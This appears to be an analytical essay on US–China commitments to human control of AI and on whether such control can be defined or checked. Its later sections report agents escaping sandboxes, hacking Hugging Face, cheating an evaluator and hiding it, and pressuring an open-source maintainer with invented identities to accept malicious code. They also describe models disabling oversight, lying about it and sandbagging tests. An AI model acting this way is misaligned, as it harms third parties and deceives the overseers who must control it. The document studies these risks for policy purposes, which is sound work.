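President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official account included the same commitment. The White House also said the two leaders wanted armed forces to develop AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", wording close to that of the sentence on military AI in China's 2023 Initiative.

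The two leaders promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which required little change from either country. People already made that decision in both countries, and no president has an obvious reason to give that power to a machine. The United States had adopted a similar policy in 2022, when it committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The leaders' promise did not limit the number of weapons, restrict any company or slow any research.

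The promise was also narrower than the nuclear clause in the first version of the American declaration on military AI, which covered every action critical to the decision, not only the decision itself. If warning software mistook a satellite launch for an incoming missile, and a president with ten minutes to respond ordered a strike, the promise would still be kept because a human made the decision. Norbert Wiener raised this problem in 1960.

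Neither government can easily check that the other is keeping the promise. They can count missile silos in satellite images, but can't see whether a launch order has to go through a person. An inspector who saw an officer at a console in a command centre might still not learn whether the software has an automatic mode. Nuclear powers are also unlikely to allow such a visit, because a rival that understood the command system might learn how to disable it.

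Verification matters less here than for many arms agreements because each leader has a strong interest in keeping the promise whatever the other does. The main reason to break it would be fear of a surprise attack that killed the leaders before they could respond.

### From Beijing to the White House

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first of three meetings with Xi that year. The two leaders adopted the aim of a "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". According to Fudan University (2026), this aim helped bring AI into their strategic dialogue. AI and cybersecurity were only lightly discussed, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were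 uncertain how much promise the new channels for dialogue held.

In July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI. Officials then held talks shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called these the two countries' first AI dialogue and noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. However, Biden administration officials had already discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

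The leaders disagreed publicly at the White House on 24 September. Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had posted earlier on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this to mean he would keep opposing guardrails, and reported that he favoured unfettered development to preserve the American lead.

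Xi's phrase "the development of AI" could refer to AI systems or to the pace and direction of the technology. Either way, he was asking for something much broader than human control over a military decision. He proposed no test, limit or inspection that either country could use to show it was complying.

### The incident channel

The written results appeared late on 25 September in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the fact sheet announced that the governments would hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, with the next meeting due by November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the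 summit.

ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reported that Beijing did not at first comment on the AI channel. By the following day, both governments had publicly confirmed the channel and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began breaking into American hospital computers, US officials might take this for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could explain that it was an accident. The call would not stop the agent, and it would be of little use if the laboratory had not noticed the escape or had not told its government.

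Berkowitz pointed out that neither side had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. The announced terms do not settle whether the United States would have to tell China about an incident like the escape of OpenAI's agent that month.

The White House also announced that the two governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, not only for the far more capable systems that researchers call superintelligence, so an American promise about SI also applies to AI systems that armies already have. China has not consistently adopted the term. Its official account of the Shenzhen meeting used 超级智能 (super intelligence) when paraphrasing Trump and 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for AI, when reporting Xi's words.

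### Shenzhen, 19 November

The leaders met again for about an hour during the 2026 APEC summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. US officials had said beforehand that the talks would focus on trade. One analyst still thought an AI security hotline was possible (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

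Xinhua, China's state news agency, published the official Chinese account the same afternoon. Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The same sixteen characters appear in China's 2021 ethics code, its 2023 Initiative and Xi's July speech, but this time the sentence has an explicit subject, "China and the United States". The duty applied to developers in 2023 and to all countries in July. In Shenzhen, Xi asked the two leading AI powers to share it.

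The account includes no reply from Trump on that point. According to the account, he proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive strategic stability" relationship, but the account does not connect the plan to AI. It does not mention human involvement in military decisions.

In his remarks to the APEC leaders that day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that he warned regulation could hamper innovation. Bloomberg reported that he also told the leaders AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

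Trump then told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He added that they had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase therefore has no established meaning and might refer to the incident channel, limits on military AI, or rules not yet written. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported that Trump said at a press conference on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together. Ordoñez's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found that Trump offered few results from the trip beyond a joint statement.

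### Bessent's account of the military agreement

Bessent gave the most specific account of the leaders' agreement in a CNBC interview on 20 November. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved".

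The requirement for human involvement covers "any" military decision, but the limit on autonomy covers only "major" actions, and Bessent did not define "major". "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". An officer who sets a weapon's parameters is involved in what it does, and so is one who approves a machine's recommendation without understanding it.

Suppose a general orders a week of drone strikes across a province and leaves the choice of each target to software. This would satisfy Bessent's last formulation, because a human launched the operation, but it would fail Article 36's test of meaningful human control over each individual attack. Bessent would probably also accept an air defence system in automatic mode, because its crew is involved and a single interception is hardly a major operation.

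The American position at the weapons talks supports a loose reading. The United States had helped remove human review of AI-selected targets from the experts' report, so it is unlikely to have accepted such review from Xi eleven weeks later.

The leaders probably discussed the subject. Bessent had travelled with Trump and handled the September talks on the incident channel. China had called for human control of weapons since 2021, so it would have found the principle easy to accept. But Bessent presented the agreement as one of the trip's major achievements, which gave him a reason to make a brief exchange sound firmer than it was.

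China's silence on the military agreement is the main reason for caution. China included the nuclear commitment in its account of the 2024 Lima meeting. Its detailed account of the 2026 Shenzhen meeting included Xi's request on AI but left out the military agreement. Official accounts are selective, and China had also been slow to confirm the incident channel. Still, on 28 November Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

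| Date | Commitment or request | Who put it on record | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in writing | Over a decision |
| 24 September 2026 | The development of AI is always under human control | Xi, in public remarks | Over systems, or over the technology as a whole |
| 25–26 September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Neither |
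| 19 November 2026 | The two countries ensure that AI always remains under human control | China, in writing, as Xi's request | Over systems |
| 19 November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in an interview | Undefined |
| 20 November 2026 | Joint AI safety rules | Trump, at a press conference | Undefined |
| 20 November 2026 | Humans are involved in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | Over decisions |

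### Why Washington accepts one kind of control and declines the other

One of the American government's two reasons for refusing global rules on AI is that they would slow innovation and make the United States lose its lead over China. Bessent told CNBC that this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. According to Reuters, Trump had said in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China.

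The other reason is sovereignty. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". This objection may explain how Trump could oppose global rules on 19 November and announce joint rules with Xi a day later. In a bilateral arrangement the United States would negotiate every word, and no international body would supervise its companies.

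Bessent said that the agreement on human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and that the race for AI supremacy would not affect it. Each country wants to avoid a war that the other's software starts by mistake, and each already has commanders whose job is to make such decisions. The agreement also places no requirements on the companies that build AI models.

The potential loss to each country if the other cheated probably matters too. If the United States keeps people in charge of major military operations and China secretly does not, the United States has given up little, since it wants its commanders in charge anyway. If American companies hold back a powerful model because they cannot yet control it, and a Chinese company builds one anyway, the United States could lose the lead that its government regards as its main protection. Without a way to check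 compliance, a duty to keep AI under control is therefore much riskier to accept than a duty to keep people in charge of military operations.

The contrast is weaker for smaller military decisions. An army that requires human approval for every shot could be at a disadvantage against one whose software chooses targets faster than people can. Bessent's wording could permit such software, because he limited the ban on autonomy to "major" actions.

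The American argument is also incomplete, because a lead over China may help against hostile use of Chinese models but does not protect Americans from losing control of their own models. The agent that escaped in September belonged to a leading American company. If the most capable systems are the hardest to control, the leading country will face this problem first.

### China's reasons for asking

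Xi presents human control as a joint responsibility of the two countries most able to develop AI. In the Shenzhen account, his request follows a passage on drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud, subjects on which he said cooperation had already worked. He wanted that cooperation to be based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". China also objects to American export controls on chips, which it says constrain its companies.

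A sceptic in Washington could see the request as China's way to slow down the United States, which is ahead. A shared duty would also give China equal standing in governing AI while American rules still deny it the best chips. China would benefit in both ways, but its concern may still be sincere. Chinese regulators have been writing about loss of control since 2024, mostly for domestic readers.

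Xi did not propose that either country test its models for loss of control, report the results or stop building a system that failed. If Trump had agreed to the sentence in Shenzhen, no American or Chinese laboratory would have had to change its work immediately. His refusal therefore made little immediate difference to safety, although an agreed principle might have given officials in the new dialogue a basis for negotiating details.

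### The G20 summit in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Most of the pending business is about trade. They have to settle proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country and decide what happens to a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

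Neither government has announced that it will present AI rules at the summit. They could still use it to publish matching accounts of the military agreement, as they did for nuclear weapons in 2024. If China's account included human involvement in military decisions, the commitment would no longer depend on Bessent's interview. The two governments would still have to define what counts as a "major" military action.

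## How the texts compare, and what carries over from weapons to AI

Any statement Trump and Xi publish in Miami will raise the same five questions as Lord Astor's 2013 promise. The main texts since then answer them as follows.

| Text | What people should control | Who has the control | Who bears the duty | By what means | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's ethics code, 2021 | AI, and people's own decisions about using it | People, including users | Everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI | Refusing, leaving or suspending AI at any time | Guidance without penalties |
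| China's weapons paper, 2022 | "Acceptable" autonomous weapons | Humans, unspecified | States | Suspension at any time | Proposal |
| China's Initiative, October 2023 | AI as a whole | Humans, unspecified | Developers | Monitoring and tracing, with no means of stopping | Proposal |
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Nothing required; control of frontier AI is a risk | Unspecified | Nobody | Study of the risks | Political declaration |
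| American-led military declaration, November 2023 | Military AI | Humans or automatic safeguards | States | Disengaging or switching off | Political declaration |
| Beijing red lines, March 2024 | Self-copying and self-improvement by AI, among other dangers | A person who approves each act | Developers, with governments as enforcers | Approval, tests, registration, audits | Scientists' statement |
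| General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | Civilian systems that decide about people | Humans, unspecified | States | Review of decisions, possibly afterwards | Non-binding resolution |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Frontier models | Humans, unspecified | Governments and developers | Safeguards and risk thresholds | Political declaration |
| US–China nuclear statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Humans, unspecified | Both governments | None given | Political commitment |
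| TC260's second framework, September 2025 | AI systems, and decisions at critical stages | People, unspecified | Mainly developers | Tests, circuit breakers, "one-click control" | Guidance |
| GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | The use and effects of autonomous weapons | People in a chain of command | States | Limits on targets, time and area; deactivation or self-destruction | Provisional draft |
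| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | AI as a whole | Humans, unspecified | All countries | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Speech |
| Bessent's account, November 2026 | Military decisions | "A human being" | The United States and China | None given | Reported oral understanding |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | How far AI may surpass people | People in general | Leading developers | Capability thresholds and safeguards | Company proposal |

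None of these texts is legally binding. Specialists wrote the most detailed ones: the CCW experts, a Chinese standards committee and a group of scientists. The nuclear statement and Bessent's account come from the top of two governments and give no means of control. That omission matters less for a single decision, which a person can control by making it, than for a whole AI system, where somebody first has to build the means of control.

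Most of the texts identify the controller only as human. The CCW experts' text is the most specific, placing weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control". The weapons texts also consistently give the duty to states, whose armed forces use the weapons. Texts on AI in general don't agree on who has the duty, and China's own texts give three different answers.

### Five conditions, tried on an AI agent

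Philosophers and engineers now use "meaningful human control" in many fields besides weapons, as Veluwenkamp (2022) noted in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the related phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human prevents accidents; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises serious actions; and to machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for training. The spread of these phrases does not show whether the requirements behind them still make sense for a general-purpose AI system.

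People usually set five conditions for human control of a weapon: an informed operator, a known target and context, limits on time and place, the ability to intervene, and an accountable person. Article 36 (2025) counted most of these among the core elements of meaningful control and added that a weapon should not change without such control.

In a hypothetical case, a flood closes a hospital's outpatient wing, and a manager asks an AI agent to rearrange the appointments. The agent can read patients' records, move appointments, send messages and book transport. It runs on a general-purpose model that other customers use to write software or legal letters.

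The manager should be informed about the agent, as an operator should be about a weapon. Pakistan explained what this involves in the last week of the expert talks on weapons, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). It said that people can judge beforehand whether using a weapon will be lawful only if its behaviour is predictable and reliable, and that investigators can hold someone to account afterwards only if its behaviour is traceable and explainable.

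A missile does one job, so its makers can test it against its likely targets, but an agent's makers design it to work out how to do tasks they did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that no test before release can cover every sequence of actions, and add that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own work. The hospital manager can still learn what the agent usually does well and where it tends to fail. Stop Killer Robots asked for a similar "adequate functional understanding" of weapons, which doesn't require a soldier to read the code.

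The condition about target and context has no direct equivalent because the model has no target. The nearest substitute is the task and the people it affects. The hospital can describe these for its own agent, but the model's developer cannot describe them for every customer. The condition therefore applies to a particular use of a model, not to the model itself.

Limits of time and place carry over better. The hospital could let its agent run for one day, open only the appointments database and send each patient at most one message, much as the GGE on LAWS draft would keep a weapon within "a defined perimeter". But a shell's range is physically limited, while an agent's limits depend on software that can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agent left its sandbox in September.

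Intervening is harder with an AI agent than with most weapons. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier state, may not work on agents that act quickly or irreversibly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks a person only after doing something irreversible. Stopping an agent can also cause harm. A loitering munition can shut itself down safely over an empty field, but an agent that stops after cancelling 900 appointments and before making new ones leaves 900 patients without appointments. The hospital could restore the old appointments, but it could not restore the day off work that a patient had already moved.

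Armies have an advantage in accountability because they already have a chain of command, which the CCW experts could build on when they wrote that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". The hospital manager, the software firm that built the agent and the developer of the model have no common superior, and each has knowledge the others lack, such as the manager's knowledge of the patients and the developer's knowledge of the model. Accountability makes sense as a condition for AI, but contracts and laws have to create a comparable chain.

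Most of the five conditions can be adapted to a particular use of an AI system, but they apply much less well to the danger that worries AI researchers. A model that copies itself to outside servers during training has no operator yet, no task from a customer and no agreed context. Controlling it depends on the developer's security, tests and monitoring, for which the law on attacks offers little guidance.

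### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to define control without tying it to attacks. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) began with autonomous weapons but intended their account for other machines too, and applied it to self-driving cars. They proposed two conditions for control, both of which a system must meet.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. To test for tracking, we therefore ask what the system would have done if things had been different. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and sorted new pictures correctly, but it was tracking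 the snow in the background rather than the animals, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

The hospital's agent might likewise leave a cancer patient's appointment alone because it is urgent, or because it is in the morning. The agent tracks the manager's reason only in the first case. In the second, it might move the patient's next appointment if that one is in the afternoon, even if it is just as urgent.

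**Tracing** means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and how it may affect the world, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The same person must meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although everyone acts in good faith, nobody has meaningful control because no one person meets both conditions.

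Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with the usual engineering idea of control, which concerns the causal link between an operator and a machine. A driver with their hands on the wheel may fail to control the car, and a distant road authority may help to control it through rules that the car follows. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that the weapons of their day could not track the distinctions that the law of war requires, but they left open whether a future autonomous weapon could meet both conditions. Campaigners who want a person to start each attack would not accept that possibility.

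Later writers have applied the two conditions to AI. *Meaningful human control* (2021) treats them as high-level design requirements for systems that combine people and AI. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) lists applications to surgical robots, medical diagnosis and smart homes, and describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem. Philosophers who started from weapons thus reached the problem of purpose that Wiener raised in 1960.

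Kozlovski also found a gap in the framework, because reasons do not always favour a single choice. If the hospital has one free slot, and one patient is in more pain while another has waited longer, a doctor might reasonably choose either. Tracking every relevant reason therefore does not determine which patient an agent should pick. Kozlovski adds that the framework is deliberately vague about how well the responsible person must understand the system, so that designers can adapt it to different settings.

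A system that tracked people's reasons perfectly would stop whenever they had good reason to stop it. People need an off switch in case tracking fails, so a demand for control over AI systems cannot rely on tracking alone. Tracing can fail too, because it requires someone to understand what the system can do, and no one can if the model hides its abilities from testers.

### Five thousand actions

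Suppose the hospital's agent takes 5,000 actions in one run, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one, which is very little time to read a patient's record. Checking them all would take about 42 hours, more than a full working week. If the agent finishes in two hours, the hospital would need 21 reviewers working without a break to keep up.

The manager could instead review a random sample of one action in twenty, which would take about two hours, as long as the run itself. But if ten of the 5,000 actions are seriously wrong, there is a 60% chance that the sample will contain none of them.

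Approving the plan beforehand takes even less time, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in its details. For example, "move routine appointments first" is a sensible plan, but the agent may still misjudge which appointments are routine.

People also get worse at reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who see many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Over time, they may also lose the skills they need to spot a mistake, because the agent now does the work that maintained those skills. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar effect in automated industry as an irony of automation, since operators become less prepared to handle a machine's failure as the machine does more of the work.

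Even a tireless reviewer of individual decisions could miss a pattern across them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary. After a week, however, most of the people it has turned away are students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. The research leader would have approved each refusal but objected to the pattern.

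For these reasons, anyone who wants to use agents has to move from approving actions to controlling the system. Baum and colleagues propose that people do most of this work before the agent starts, by writing down the purposes of the task, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. Afterwards, people would inspect the results, including patterns across many actions, and revise the instructions. At the hospital, the manager might allow the agent to move routine appointments but require it to refer any delay in cancer treatment to a doctor. If it refers 60 cases and the doctor spends five minutes on each, the doctor makes those 60 decisions in five hours.

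The other 4,940 actions are not, even if the manager can switch the agent off at any moment. If action 3,112 postpones a patient's heart scan by six weeks and the manager does not know about the scan, the manager has no reason to press the switch. Letting something happen amounts to a decision only if a person knows about it and has time to object. Switching the agent off afterwards would prevent further actions, but it would not mean that anyone had decided on the delay.

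The manager may still have to answer for the delay. Baum and colleagues distinguish blame from answerability, which is a duty to explain and justify what happened. They think this duty remains even when the person in charge did nothing wrong. Several parties can also be fully answerable at once, so the hospital could not avoid answering by pointing to the developer. A person can therefore remain accountable after losing control over individual decisions, provided that they accepted accountability before the agent started.

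For the same reason, a general agreement on human control of AI would not give the weapons campaigners what they want, and Bessent's rule on military decisions would not apply to a civilian model that nobody can stop. The EU's AI Act requires both kinds of control for high-risk systems. As Baum and colleagues note, overseers must be able to override a particular output and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

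Control set up in advance carries a risk that Baum and colleagues call an illusion of control. An organisation can write instructions, keep logs and hold regular inspections without affecting what the agent does. They think their scheme makes this easier to detect but cannot rule it out. They conclude that if nobody can yet build an agent that meets their requirements, organisations should put off using agents for high-risk work.

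### Which humans?

The phrase "human control" does not specify which humans have control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition leaves this open, and that a system can be under meaningful human control while it pursues bad goals. In their example, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander understands it, so the weapon meets both conditions even though the attack is unlawful.

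Governments could satisfy the civilian texts in the same way. For example, a police force might use cameras that recognise every dissident in a city. The system would be under human control if officers could correct it and switch it off at any time, even though the people it watches would not control it.

The demand for human control can even help those who want power over others. A government might cite it as a reason to license only the companies it trusts. A company might cite it as a reason to keep its model's weights secret, so that nobody else can run the model or switch it off. Either measure might make AI safer, but it would also concentrate power.

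This is a serious objection to treating human control as a sufficient goal, but a weak objection to treating it as a necessary one. Laws against abuse of power apply to people and institutions, so they can restrain a machine only if a person or institution controls it. A court order against a surveillance system, for example, is useless if nobody can stop the system.

Drafters could still reduce the problem by specifying who holds the control and what the people affected can do about it. Baum and colleagues want people affected by an agent's actions to have recognised standing to demand an explanation. A patient whose scan moved could then question the hospital without knowing how the model works. Baum and colleagues concede that only institutions can provide that standing and the money and time to use it. Of the texts in the table, the closest to this proposal are China's ethics code, which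 includes a right to refuse an AI service, and the General Assembly's resolution, which includes the review of automated decisions.

### Vague by design

Governments have used the freedom that Article 36 left them to define "meaningful". The broad phrase requiring human control was accepted, but in the week that Türkiye put its narrow reading of the experts' text on record, Russia objected to terms that would have made that requirement more specific. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the meeting that it did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how they would work in practice. It offered to help define the terms but would not accept them without definitions.

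The case for starting with a vague term is that it gives opponents something to negotiate. In 2013 "meaningful human control" was little more than a slogan with three requirements. By December 2025 a group that included Russia and the United States had provisionally agreed on a list of measures for autonomous weapons. Besides the limits and means of deactivation, the GGE on LAWS draft covers training, "understandable human-machine interfaces", steps against automation bias, and investigation of incidents. Governments that opposed a ban would probably not have joined talks that began with such a list.

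By then the exact phrase mattered less, even to campaigners. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch was willing to accept either "meaningful human control" or the experts' "context-appropriate human judgment and control". It cared more that the draft should explicitly prohibit weapons that inherently lack such control. The draft required states to ensure control but contained no such prohibition.

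The talks also show how easily agreed content can disappear. An earlier draft required a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. That requirement was missing in December and back by the last week of talks, when Stop Killer Robots welcomed its return, but the final report left it out again. According to Human Rights Watch, the report also refers only to humanitarian law, whereas the draft had covered all international law. The group still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

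Some observers and former military officials now think states should consider a new process outside the CCW and its consensus rule, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The vague term brought everyone into the talks and helped them write down what control might involve, but it did not make anyone accept the result.

A similar start could work for AI in general, but only if somebody then drafts a text. The CCW had a group of experts tasked with producing one, and still took twelve years to get from the slogan to the list. No international body has the task of working out what "AI always remains under human control" requires.

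## Whether human control of an AI system can be checked

Even if governments agreed on what human control of AI requires, somebody would have to check whether a given system meets the requirement. A company that says its model is under human control may be making any of three claims:

- People can stop it.
- It stays within the task they authorised.
- It would not resist correction if it were more capable.

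Different claims about human control need different evidence. To check that people can stop a system, an inspector can run a drill, ordering a shutdown and timing it. An agent that deletes the wrong files and then halts on command would pass this drill, although it left its task. To check that a system stays within its task, the inspector needs a written description of the task and a complete record of what the system did. A claim about control of a more capable system is a prediction, so neither a drill nor a record can settle it.

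### What the International AI Safety Report found

The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". This covers a case that the older wording, "no clear path to regaining control", arguably left out, in which people know how to regain control, for instance by switching off a country's data centres, but doing so would be ruinous.

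According to the report, loss of control would require an AI system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and operates in an environment that gives it the opportunity. The evidence at the time came mostly from laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Some scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. But models lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers.

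The scientists concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. They found that experts were deeply divided about the future, and that there was too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour seen so far would carry over to stronger systems.

Part of this assessment was out of date within months. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the incident by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio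 said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The UN panel says people have lost control of an autonomous AI system once they can no longer "reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. The Hugging Face incident arguably meets this definition, because nobody constrained the agents for weeks. It does not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people stopped the agents without extreme cost. Two inspectors using different definitions could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether OpenAI had lost control.

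### Does it stay within its task?

On 4 August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents had gone well beyond their task in one of its tests. Its *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation of hacking ability, in which agents had to solve a challenge inside a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. Staff ran seven models a total of 122 times on two such networks. To measure the models' full ability, they left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so these were not the public versions of the models.

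In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

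AISI urged caution about the result because it had seen only a few events, under unusual conditions, and could not say how likely they would be elsewhere. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although some agents behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI was also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, and to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test.

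The evaluation was also not designed to test control. AISI called the actions unauthorised, but it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit what they did online, because such instructions had not clearly been necessary with earlier models. To check whether a system stays within its task, an inspector would have to set the limits before the run.

The clean runs are weaker evidence than they look. The five other models had about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in one run out of twenty has a 63% chance of completing nine clean runs. Even 122 clean runs of a single model would not be conclusive, because a model that misbehaves in one run out of fifty has about a one in twelve chance of producing them. These calculations also assume that the runs do not affect each other, but in AISI's test one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same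 challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) attribute such incidents more to companies than to AI. They argue that the system in the Hugging Face case "did exactly what it was built to do". If people give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and enforce norms weakly, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. They think the UN panel's emphasis on the model shifts blame away from the company, and that corporate liability is already sufficient grounds for action, without relying on a contested theory about catastrophe. They also warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of its motives, since a model produces whatever text is plausible given its training and the context.

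AISI's account partly supports them, since it lists AISI's own decisions among the causes, including the open internet access and the lack of monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. Under either reading, an inspector would do much the same work, examining the company's permissions, monitoring and records as well as the model. A court would also need those records before it could hold anyone liable.

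The disagreement matters more for future systems. Good security practice should solve the problem if its only cause is careless companies, but a careful company could also lose control if training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI fears.

### Can people stop it?

The agents began acting outside their task on 25 July, three days before AISI's security alert on 28 July. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. A shutdown drill would have measured that response time, but not the delay before the alert.

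OpenAI took longer to discover its agents' role in the breach. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and a day later the company found evidence that its agents were responsible. OpenAI accepted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

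An inspector should therefore measure how long people take to notice a problem as well as how long they take to stop the system. The inspector could do this by staging a harmless violation without telling the monitoring staff when to expect it, as in an unannounced fire drill.

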